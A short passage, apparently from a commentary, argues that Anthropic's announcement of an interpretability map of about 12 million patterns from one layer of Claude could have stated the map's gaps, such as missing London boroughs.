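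Anthropic could have summarized the map's limits under its headline, even in an announcement too short for the whole table. It could have said that it had listed about 12 million patterns from one layer of Claude, that about four in ten London boroughs had no entry even though Claude could name them all, and that it did not know how many other concepts were missing.
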